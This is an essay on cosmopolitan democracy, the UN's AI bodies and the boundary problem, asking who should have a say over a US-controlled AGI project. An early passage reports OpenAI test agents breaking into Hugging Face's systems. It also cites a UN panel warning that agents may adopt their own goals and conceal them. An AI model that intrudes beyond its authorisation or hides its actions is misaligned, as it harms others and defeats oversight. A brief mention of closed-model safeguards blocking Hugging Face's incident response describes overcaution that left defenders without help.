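# Cosmopolitan Democracy and a Global Parliament for Governing AGI

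## Who decides about advanced AI now, and what say other countries have

Cosmopolitan democracy is the theory that democratic institutions should exist at regional and global levels alongside those of states, and should represent individuals as well as governments. Its best-known proposal is a parliamentary assembly at the United Nations that could grow into a world parliament. Political theorists developed the theory in the 1990s with war, trade and the environment in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It poses the same problem more acutely, because a few companies in one country lead the attempt to build it and people in every country will live with the result.

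### The technology and its makers

Researchers disagree about how far the best systems of late 2026 fall short of AGI, partly because they disagree about what should count as AGI. It is clearer that AI is becoming more capable. The most capable systems, known as frontier models, now work as agents, which take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). That means roughly a three- to eightfold rise in a year.

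An incident that summer helps explain why outsiders want a say. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe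 loss of control, but it warned that a local failure could spread across national borders.

The leading developers are American largely because of money and hardware. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and buildings and electricity to run them. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, is American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the largest cloud-computing businesses, are also American, as are many of the investors most willing to fund the work. The US government also restricts exports of advanced chips to China, the closest rival.

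### Who takes the decisions

Four decisions matter most to people who will live with AGI without building it: whether to train a more capable model, whose instructions and values it should follow, who may use it, and when to stop. The company developing the model makes each decision first and usually has the final say.

Formal authority lies with the companies' boards of directors, which are chosen in quite different ways. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created a trust with the power to elect most of its directors, and the trust's members hold no shares in the company. At Google's parent, Alphabet, the two founders' special shares carry a majority of the votes. None of these companies reserves a board seat for someone chosen by the public, in the United States or abroad. Boards can also have less power in practice than they do formally.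 When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days.

Company staff write the documents that set out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They also set the terms of access, which affected Hugging Face when it was dealing with an intrusion. Its French chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had turned to closed American models for help and that the models' safeguards had blocked them. The team fought off the intrusion with an open model from China, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Altman told the Council, presumably to reassure it, that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, but OpenAI made the first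 decision itself and would make the next one too.

The US executive branch has so far asked for access to models but has not claimed control over them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The framework is voluntary (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, so people outside the process, including Americans,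 could not read the terms. A second order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September, when the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Congress could go much further by requiring a licence for large training runs, creating a regulator or banning a class of system outright, and its members answer to American voters. US courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, which makes it hard to sue over a danger that everyone on earth shares. Foreigners can sue, but under American law and before American judges. In a post that Roytburg quotes, Trump summed up the system as "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, which enforces federal law.

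A US-controlled AGI project is one in which a US company, the US government or both make the final decisions. It would answer to company directors, the president, legislators and judges. Citizens of other countries have no part in choosing any of these people, except that those who own shares in the company can help elect its directors.

### Four grades of institutional voice

People influence decisions in all sorts of ways, by lobbying, by protest, by knowing the right person. Institutional voice is narrower. It is a standing, rule-based part in a decision, one that the decision-maker cannot withdraw when it becomes awkward. It comes in four grades, and other fields already offer examples of each:

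- The right to be informed. Under a convention that governments adopted after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, a state must promptly notify countries that a nuclear accident on its territory may affect. The neighbours learn of the danger. They get no say in how the plant runs.
- The right to be consulted. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government considering, say, a power station that could seriously harm the environment across a border must consult the country on the other side before it decides. It has to take the comments into account, and it may still build.
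- The right to vote. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. A government on the losing side must apply the law all the same.
- The right to block. NATO admits a new member only if every existing member agrees. Turkey and Hungary used that rule to hold up Sweden's entry until 2024.

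A country's grade depends on the decision in question. A country may have a full vote on the wording of a UN resolution about AI but no part in OpenAI's choice to train a model. For AGI, the grade that matters is for decisions about training, values, access and stopping. Even the US government's formal grade on these decisions is modest at present. Its review before release allows it to be informed and perhaps consulted, and only because the companies cooperate voluntarily. But it can raise its grade through legislation whenever it chooses, which no other government can do with a company on American soil.

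### How the United Nations decides

Most of the channels open to other countries run through the UN. All 193 member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, which needs a two-thirds majority to pass important resolutions and a simple majority for the rest. Outside the UN's internal business, such as its budget, the Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council has the main responsibility for peace and security, and it can make decisions that every member state must carry out, including sanctions. Ten of its fifteen members are elected for two-year terms, and the other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent. A decision of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The Council is the one UN body that could order a government to restrain an AI project, but the United States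 could veto any such order directed at it.

### The channels open to other countries

The oldest channel is ordinary diplomacy. Governments can press Washington directly or work through smaller forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the AI summits that Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted. Roytburg reports that in July 2026 China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China pitched it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Some outside countries therefore want a say so they can slow the leaders down,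 while others want access to the technology the leaders have.

A government can regulate the sale of an American model within its own territory, as the European Union does through its AI Act, or forbid it. This amounts to a right to block access to one market. The government has no formal say over how the model is trained, what values it has, or whether its development stops. It can raise these issues through diplomacy, and American officials may or may not listen.

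Some of the developers have asked for more than this. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The next steps would be ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. An alert system with binding rules would give every government the first grade, the right to be informed. That same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

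The newest source of information is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 by the same resolution that set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Forty experts from all five UN regions sit on the Panel in a personal capacity, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They assess existing research and must present their findings at every Dialogue. Their first report came out on 1 July 2026 and covered topics from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. It took three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report's central warning, on the page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The experts also warned that governments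 need evidence in order to act but may be too late by the time it is clear. Bengio said in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable.

Salvaggio argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the UN panel's report adopted a definition of AI that doesn't mention the people who develop and train it. He said earlier definitions had already moved in that direction, and that policies based on this one would repeat the omission. He grants that the report elsewhere traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. His objection still has force, because people can't ask for a say in a decision if the official description leaves out those who make it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of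 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientific bodies lose their authority if they fail to balance governments' desire for science that fits political realities with scientists' need for freedom from political influence.

The Panel earns the first grade because it now gives governments with no AI laboratory of their own the same scientific assessment as everyone else, which is useful. The reservation is that it cannot compel a company to show it an unreleased model or disclose a planned training run, and its brief on the Hugging Face breach reached governments only after the breach had happened.

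Governments can respond through the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls it the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. It finds little common ground on principles in the statements that delegations submitted. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Delegations offered very little on a forum to keep AI development from threatening peace or security, but they repeatedly raised universal access to the technology.

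The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, in which protecting children stood out among the recurring themes. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that including every country makes the forum legitimate but also makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator, a tension he sees in every universal process. The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They have the harder task of holding consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027.

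The Dialogue formally belongs in the second grade, because it gives states a regular opportunity to give their views. But governments use it to consult one another about AI governance in general. They can comment on the four decisions that matter for AGI, but no developer has to submit those decisions to them or respond to their comments.

Most countries cannot join the talks on AI between the most powerful governments. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that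 nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both governments would now call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council still used "AI" in the text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

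If the channel comes to operate by rule, China will gain the first grade of say, a right to be informed about serious incidents. This may grow into a larger say, since the United States and China each have something the other wants. The other 191 UN members have no seat in the talks and no right to hear of an incident, even one that began in an American laboratory and reached their own networks.

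Other countries can therefore speak at length in forums that make no decisions about frontier models, but they are absent when the two leading powers discuss them. In both settings, governments, some of them unelected, speak for their populations. Supporters of a UN parliamentary assembly want to add representatives of the people themselves, in a body that would at first only advise. Could a global parliament go beyond keeping other countries informed and heard, and give them a vote on what a US-controlled AGI project does, or the power to stop it?

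## Cosmopolitan democracy as a theory

The case for a global parliament predates the AI industry. In the early 1990s, after the Cold War, a group of mostly European thinkers asked why democracy should stop at national borders. David Held, a British political theorist, and Daniele Archibugi, of the Italian National Research Council, did the most to develop a theory from that question. Richard Falk, an American international lawyer, had worked towards similar conclusions for longer and placed more hope in citizens' movements. In 2001, he and Andrew Strauss argued for a global parliament in *Foreign Affairs*.

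In *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), Archibugi and Held apply the theory to towns as well as global bodies. They want citizens to take part in world politics "parallel to and independently from" their own governments. For example, a Brazilian who disagreed with Brazil's foreign minister would have someone else to speak for her abroad.

### Held's argument from autonomy

The philosophical groundwork is mostly Held's. Held (2003), in *Cosmopolitanism*, does not number his steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

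1. Every person is equally entitled to autonomy, the freedom to direct her own life without arbitrary interference.
2. Autonomy requires a share in controlling the powers that significantly shape one's life.
3. Many of those powers now act across borders.
4. Democratic control must therefore extend across borders too.

Held draws the first premise from the public life of democracies, where people already regard one another as free and equal citizens, rather than from a theory of human nature. This is open to the objection that he is exporting a Western idea. He replies that a principle's origin does not settle whether it is valid, and he proposes testing validity by whether one could defend the principle to anybody, whatever their country or attachments. The justification "it serves my country" fails this test, as does any claim that some people's lives count for less. The test is less effective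 against someone who accepts that everyone has equal worth but denies that everyone should have an equal political say. Culp and Sawyer (2024), in *Post Post-Cold War Democratic Theory*, mention the Confucian philosopher Bai Tongdong, whose defence of rule by merit questions political equality.

That puts more weight on the second premise, which can reasonably be doubted. A woman who lives beside a foreign-owned chemical plant might gain more from strict safety law, an honest inspector and a right to sue than from one vote among millions. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, whom Archibugi and Held count among their critics, similarly think that international bodies should be accountable and governments should obey the law, but that neither requires a world parliament. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, can answer that protection others can withdraw at will leaves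 a person dependent on their goodwill, however well they treat her in the meantime.

Another objection, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy*, is that one vote in a constituency of seven billion would be practically meaningless. But India has more than 900 million registered voters, and few people think Indians would lose nothing if elections stopped. A vote matters because a large group can vote together to remove the people in charge. So the premise holds up in the modest form that autonomy requires some dependable control over powers that could otherwise do as they like with us, and an equal vote is one way to get it. How much a decision must affect people before they deserve a say is a separate dispute.

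The third premise is empirical, and the evidence mostly supports Held. He points to global warming, volatile financial markets and epidemics, and speaks of "overlapping communities of fate", groups of people who share a danger without sharing a government. *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics* (Archibugi, 2004) gives the clearest example, France's nuclear tests at Mururoa, in the South Pacific, in 1995 and 1996. France, an old democracy, decided on the tests by its normal procedures. The French public gained whatever security the tests provided, while people in the South Pacific bore the radiation risk. Archibugi is sure the French would have reacted differently to tests near Paris.

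His account omits that the inhabitants of French Polynesia, where Mururoa lies, were French citizens and could vote in French elections. They numbered roughly 220,000 in a country of nearly 60 million. Their votes did not protect them, and votes in a far larger global electorate might not have either.

Some sceptics attack the third premise by pointing out that nation-states have not faded as many writers of the 1990s expected. Culp and Sawyer find little merit left in the claim that globalisation would overcome the nation. But the premise does not depend on that claim. France's neighbours had a problem precisely because France was a strong state in full control of what it was doing. A US-controlled AGI project would put the rest of the world in much the same position.

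The fourth step does not follow from the other three alone. Outsiders might regain some control in other ways, for instance if their governments bargained hard with the state concerned. A global body might also be too remote to give anyone control. Archibugi quotes the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who expected the international system to stay "below any reasonable threshold of democracy". Dahl feared that trying to extend democracy beyond the state would end in rule by expert guardians.

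Held partly fills the gap by specifying when a decision belongs above the state: when the people it significantly affects form a cross-border group, when lower levels cannot manage the matter satisfactorily, and when his principles can be upheld only in a transnational setting. The argument therefore does not justify global institutions in general. Their supporters have to make the case issue by issue, including by showing that a new body would do better than ordinary diplomacy.

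### The institutions

Under the principle of subsidiarity, each decision is made as close as possible to the people it affects and moves to a higher level only when the lower one cannot handle it. Held pairs this with inclusiveness, which requires that everyone significantly affected have a chance to influence the result. Together, the two principles move power down as well as up. Housing, sanitation and policing stay with the city, region or state, while world health and the environment move to higher levels. Held expects endless disputes over where to draw the lines, but he would rather have them in public, under agreed rules, than let dominant states and markets settle them.

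At the upper levels he wants five things:

- A global assembly, either a reformed UN General Assembly or a new body beside it. It would pass framework laws that set common standards and leave lower levels to fill in the detail.
- Regional parliaments in places such as Latin America and Africa, and a stronger one in the European Union.
- Public scrutiny of bodies such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, perhaps by elected supervisors.
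- Referendums across several countries, or all of them, on disputed priorities.
- An international police and military capability, for use as a last resort.

Held and Archibugi have not always described the same assembly. In 2003 Held wrote of one made up of "all democratic states and agencies", which would apparently exclude China. Archibugi preferred to include undemocratic states, hoping membership would help democratise them, and he called a world parliament a cardinal institution of global democracy. By 2011 both proposed an assembly similar in composition to the European Parliament, an idea that the campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly has pursued. They doubted that it would have effective powers in the short or medium term, but thought it could represent people whom no government speaks for, such as refugees, stateless groups and the subjects of dictatorships. It could also advise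 on who should decide disputed questions, such as those over whale hunting and the running of the internet.

Courts matter as much as parliaments in this scheme. Cosmopolitan law would protect individuals directly, whatever their nationality, and bind governments in how they treat foreigners as well as citizens. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. Archibugi and Held want to make that jurisdiction compulsory, and they note that sixty-six states had already accepted it voluntarily. The states whose acceptance would matter most have tended to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. France did so in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States did so in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels.

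Archibugi goes further and would drop the idea of sovereignty altogether. If two levels of government both claimed authority over a matter, a court would decide between them under a global constitution. He admits that this is visionary. He also suggests that courts could come before parliaments, as they often did in the history of liberal states, where judges helped create shared rules.

Held and Archibugi both separate near aims from distant ones. Held starts with a UN that lives up to its Charter by carrying out the human rights conventions and enforcing the ban on states using force at their own discretion. He says this would leave the hierarchy of states, "with the US in pole position", largely unchanged. In his 1995 book *Democracy and the Global Order*, he listed a second UN chamber and a reformed Security Council among the short-term aims, and a global parliament with limited powers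 to raise revenue among the long-term ones. Archibugi declines to describe a final destination and argues that each small step is worth taking for its own sake.

The gradual approach makes the theory easier to act on, but reform could stop at an advisory assembly. Such an assembly would give people at most the second grade of institutional voice, the right to be consulted, and they would still lack the share of control that Held's second premise requires.

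### How it differs from its neighbours

Archibugi wants cosmopolitan democracy to consist of voluntary, revocable alliances among institutions that share coercive power under the supervision of judges. Critics often treat the term as a euphemism for world government, in which a central government would have coercive authority over every country. Immanuel Kant feared that such a government would become a "soulless despotism", and Archibugi says that he and his allies have never asked for one.

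The two are closer than he suggests. Held does want an international force, and if a powerful state defied both the assembly and the court, either somebody would compel it or it would get its way. The philosopher Luke Ulaş has argued that any form of global democracy needs a world state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Archibugi answers that states often respect rules nobody can enforce because they care about their reputation. That is true of many rules, but it is least reliable when a great power believes its security is at stake.

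The intergovernmental model sets a much lower standard, under which world politics is democratic enough if each state is a democracy and speaks for its citizens abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that only about half of all states are democracies, and that officials in international bodies gain discretion that governments struggle to take back. Archibugi adds that neither obvious way of counting governments' votes works well. With one vote per state, countries holding 5 per cent of the world's people can form a majority in the General Assembly. If votes followed population, six countries could outvote everyone else. Mururoa is also a problem for the model, because France was a democracy and was speaking for its citizens.

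Culp and Sawyer describe a newer version of the model, by Barbara Buckinx, that is harder to dismiss. Buckinx thinks that for some time to come only states will have enough influence to check bodies like the International Monetary Fund. She wants citizens to monitor how their own government acts in these bodies and press it to defend democratic values. This requires no new parliament, but it works best for people whose government responds to them and has influence with other governments, and in much of the world governments do neither.

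The philosopher Thomas Pogge reduces moral cosmopolitanism to three beliefs: individual people are the ultimate units of moral concern, all of them count equally, and everyone ought to treat them that way. It need not lead to any new institution. A company director in San Francisco could act on it by giving a Kenyan's interests the same weight as a Californian's, without asking either of them. Held and Maffettone, in *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*, think this outlook now sets the limits of reasonable disagreement in the field, which would leave institutions as the subject of debate.

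The case of Mururoa shows how far apart the four positions are in practice.

| Theory | Who speaks for people above the state | Who has the last word | What a resident of Fiji would have had over the French tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitan democracy | Their own representatives, alongside governments | Depends on the issue; courts settle disputes | A representative in a regional or global assembly, and a court with jurisdiction over France |
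| World state | A world parliament and government | The world government | A vote for a parliament that could forbid the tests |
| Intergovernmental model | Their national government | Each state | Fiji's diplomats |
| Moral cosmopolitanism alone | Nobody in particular | Whoever has it now | A moral claim on French decision-makers |

### The charge that it serves Western power

Left-wing critics and realists, who see world politics as a contest of power and interest, have long suspected that cosmopolitan democracy would serve the powerful. Danilo Zolo, Peter Gowan and David Chandler argued that institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and NATO already serve the United States and its allies. In their view, stronger global bodies would weaken other countries' independence, and talk of a lawful world order would provide excuses for war. Brennan (2001), in *Cosmopolitanism and Internationalism*,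 asked whether world government could ever escape its imperialist heritage. Roper (2019), a Marxist critic, argues in *Reformism on a Global Scale* that global democracy cannot work until socialism has replaced capitalism worldwide.

Archibugi agrees that the United States has too much power but disputes the remedy. He thinks sovereignty has done more to help governments abuse their own citizens than to protect weak states from strong ones, and that democratic international institutions would probably push the United States towards a foreign policy more in keeping with its own constitution. He answers the Marxists that business interests are divided, and that global institutions give people a place to manage conflicts of interest. For example, certifying where diamonds come from can reduce funding for a civil war.

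He has a point on sovereignty, but the record since gives the critics a good deal of support. The International Criminal Court was the one major reform to come out of the 1990s. By 2011 Archibugi and Held were complaining that it had pursued mostly African suspects and had held nobody responsible for war crimes by occupying forces in Afghanistan and Iraq. They warned that such selective justice might reinforce the existing distribution of power. After the court issued a warrant in 2024 for Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel, a close American ally, the United States imposed sanctions on court officials. A global institution can evidently come under attack when it refuses to defer to the powerful, even though deferring can make it selective.

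Critics also question the design. Parliaments and constitutions of this kind developed in Europe and North America, and Jan Aart Scholte, among others, doubts that they should be the model for everyone. Archibugi and Held accept that Western authors have written most of the agenda so far, and they say they are willing to rethink its aims. Jamila Mascat, whose article Culp and Sawyer introduce, questions whether justice is possible, at home or globally, without first repairing the wrongs of colonialism, which a new global assembly would not do by itself.

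### Who would bring it about

Cosmopolitan democrats face the question, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, of whether the International Monetary Fund would readily give up its control over global finance. For years they had no full answer. In 2011 Archibugi and Held tried to give one. They described several paths to cosmopolitan democracy, including fairer treatment of immigrants, foreign policies that back democrats abroad, stronger courts and a world assembly, and then looked for groups with reasons to support each one.

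They begin with the world's poorest people, who would gain most from cosmopolitan democracy but have the least power to demand it. Migrants have some leverage because rich economies depend on their labour. Campaign groups are often well informed and strongly motivated, but they are unelected, and heads of government often point this out to protesters. Trade unions have an internationalist tradition, but pay differs so much between Sweden and China that it is difficult for workers to act together. Political parties belong to international federations that inspire little loyalty, although one, the Socialist International, has published plans for UN reform.

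Multinational companies are the most powerful group on the list. Archibugi and Held expect them to want effective global rules where uncertainty costs them money, such as in contract law and crime prevention, but do not expect them to want cosmopolitan democracy. AI developers fit this pattern so far. The verification measures and incident reports that Amodei and Altman requested at the Security Council would make the industry's environment safer without giving outsiders a vote.

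All this identifies who would benefit from reform but explains much less about how they would achieve it. Archibugi and Held compare the world's poor with the domestic poor, who gained a great deal when they won the right to vote. But European workers could strike, and their governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. A farmer in Malawi has no comparable leverage over the US Senate. Archibugi and Held concede that their project had achieved "very modest results so far" and that most proposals of the previous two decades had led to nothing. They take comfort from the end of the Cold War, which hardly anybody had predicted. That is a fair reason not to rule out reform, but it does little to show that reform is likely.

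### What national democracies might lose

Some of the strongest resistance to cosmopolitan democracy comes from places where democracy works well. Archibugi observes that Switzerland joined the UN only in 2002 and that Norwegians have twice voted to stay out of the European Union. He takes their resistance seriously because, on democracy, these communities "have more to teach than to learn". They worry that governments use international commitments to escape control at home, with ministers making agreements abroad in private and then telling voters they have no choice. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka adds that democratic politics is "politics in the vernacular", conducted in a language ordinary people share. Archibugi replies that democracy works in several languages in India and Switzerland. A deeper objection is that the world's population is not a people at all.

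Archibugi replies mainly by comparing Finland with Norway. He considers Norway's autonomy more endangered because Finland, as a full member of the European Union, can argue about the Union's rules from within, while Norway cannot. The evidence supports him on this point, since Norway adopts a large share of the Union's economic law without voting on it in return for access to the European market.

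The reply works for countries already bound by outside decisions, but less well for a country that can act alone. Norway would trade a largely formal independence for a vote, whereas the United States would give up real control if it accepted global decisions about AI. American voters would lose some of their say so that other people could gain some. One can defend this on Held's principles, since Americans were never entitled to sole control over a decision that endangers Kenyans. It would still be a loss, and Archibugi's Nordic example does not show otherwise.

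Archibugi also plays down his disagreement with Dahl as mainly a matter of words. He asks whether Dahl, if he favoured more open and accountable international bodies, would really have objected to a parliamentary assembly at the UN. Perhaps he would not have. But the word "democratic" still matters, because people owe a democratic decision a kind of respect that they do not owe to expert advice. An assembly that called itself democratic before it had earned the name could claim more obedience than it deserved.

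### The idea in 2026

Attitudes to global institutions have changed since Held and Archibugi began their work. Afnan's *Whither global democracy?* (2025) describes a backlash against globalisation that has weakened the belief that strong global institutions are feasible or desirable. Populist leaders have found international bodies easy to attack. In an essay published online in January 2026, Culp and Sawyer say that the cosmopolitan approach has "consistently run into an infeasibility problem" because global institutions have proved neither inclusive enough nor strong enough.

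Many scholars have responded by asking how to make existing bodies somewhat more accountable, equal or open, rather than designing a complete system. In 2016, the political scientist Michael Zürn compared four models with the evidence on institutions and public attitudes. He judged the most plausible to be a loose arrangement in which many bodies, at different levels, are subject to different democratic checks. This is close to what Archibugi and Held had come to advocate, but it relies less on a parliament.

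The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin is more hopeful. Its *Democracy Without Borders* (2026) revisits a speech given ten years earlier by the constitutional lawyer Ingolf Pernice, one of the institute's founding directors. Like Archibugi, Pernice rejected a world state. He wanted a democratic layer above the state, built up from the individual citizen and limited by subsidiarity, and he thought the internet made this realistic for the first time. HIIG concedes that the vision "remains unrealised" and that the companies running the main platforms now shape much of the public debate on which it depended. But it sees his approach confirmed in the European Union's recent laws on digital services, digital markets and AI.

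Those laws are real achievements at the regional level. The European Parliament helped write them, and residents of the market they cover can vote out the Parliament's members. HIIG notes that a decision by Meta can affect people in Germany, Brazil and Kenya at once without a vote in any national parliament. European law now offers Germans some protection, but Kenyans had no part in making it. To close that gap, HIIG suggests a system of platform councils, in which users, civil society groups and experts would oversee how companies treat speech and visibility. Someone would have to decide how users around the world choose the councils' members and how many seats Kenyans get.

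## Who should have a say in decisions about AGI

Someone has to decide whom a platform council or world assembly should represent before allocating its seats. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote cannot solve it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote, and before that who may make that decision, and so on without end. Many theorists have therefore looked for a test of membership that does not depend on existing borders. Two tests dominate the debate, and they lead to different conclusions about who should have a say in decisions about AGI.

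### Being affected and being subjected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Archon Fung and Sean Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". Their modern example comes from a novel by Neal Stephenson, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. The countries that are harmed have no democratic way to object, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. Training an AGI raises much the same problem, because it could affect people in other countries who have no democratic way to object.

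Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) illustrates this with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The all-subjected principle usually includes fewer people than the all-affected principle. For example, a Canadian steelworker may lose his job because of an American tariff, but he is not bound by American law.

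Each principle comes in several versions. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect a person to give her a say, and whether any interest counts or only an important one. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, would count people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives. Lagerspetz offers the most exact wording, which says that competent adults should have an equal right to take part if, and only if, the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. This excludes anyone whose interests are unlikely to be significantly affected. Other theorists would give each person a say in proportion to her stake rather than an equal say.

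Scholars also disagree about whose decisions the principle should cover. Robert Dahl applied it to governments, while Fung and Gray report that most contributors to their book extend it to companies and other private bodies. Without that extension, the principle would not cover most decisions about AGI.

The main choice in interpreting the all-subjected principle is whether people are subjected to a state by its laws or by its use of force. On the legal version, a state owes a say to everyone its laws claim to bind, including some people abroad. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), notes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who forge their currency or plan terrorism, wherever they do it. On the coercive version, a state owes a say to everyone it coerces, whatever the law says about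 membership. *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy* (Theuns 2021) explains that Arash Abizadeh used this version to argue that states must justify their borders to the people they keep out. For example, US guards coerce a Honduran when they turn her back in Texas, even though she has no vote in the United States.

### Goodin's near-global electorate

In 2007 Goodin argued that the all-affected principle, followed consistently, would give almost everybody a vote. Suppose a company has to choose between using its computing power to automate call centres, which would put workers in Manila out of work, and using it to search for new drugs, which would help patients in Lagos. If only those whom the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can know who is eligible until the decision has been made, because automating would entitle the workers to vote and searching for drugs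 would entitle the patients. Goodin concludes that everyone whom any of the options could affect should vote.

The people affected by a decision include those whom an option nobody put forward would have helped or hurt. Someone chose the agenda, so these people have a claim to vote on it as well. Money, time and computing power can nearly always go to some other purpose, so almost everyone has something at stake in almost every decision. Goodin accepted that this meant giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He granted that this was impractical and asked which workable institutions would come closest.

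Lagerspetz thinks that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and that it defeats the purpose, because theorists wanted a rule for drawing boundaries and this reading justifies none. It also does not identify a second-best electorate. If eight billion people cannot practically vote on a training run, that does not mean American voters should decide because they are the next available group. The reasons against asking everyone may also be reasons against asking only Americans.

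The two also disagree about whether too large an electorate does any harm. Goodin thinks it does not, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. In Lagerspetz's example, a decision affects a thousand people and leaves a million others untouched. If the million vote at random, the gap between their yes and no votes will typically be about a thousand (the square root of a million), as large as the whole affected group. Even if the thousand were unanimous, they would lose about one time in six. Real voters do not vote at random, and if prejudice tilts the million by only 50.1 per cent to 49.9, their majority of 2,000 outvotes the thousand every time.

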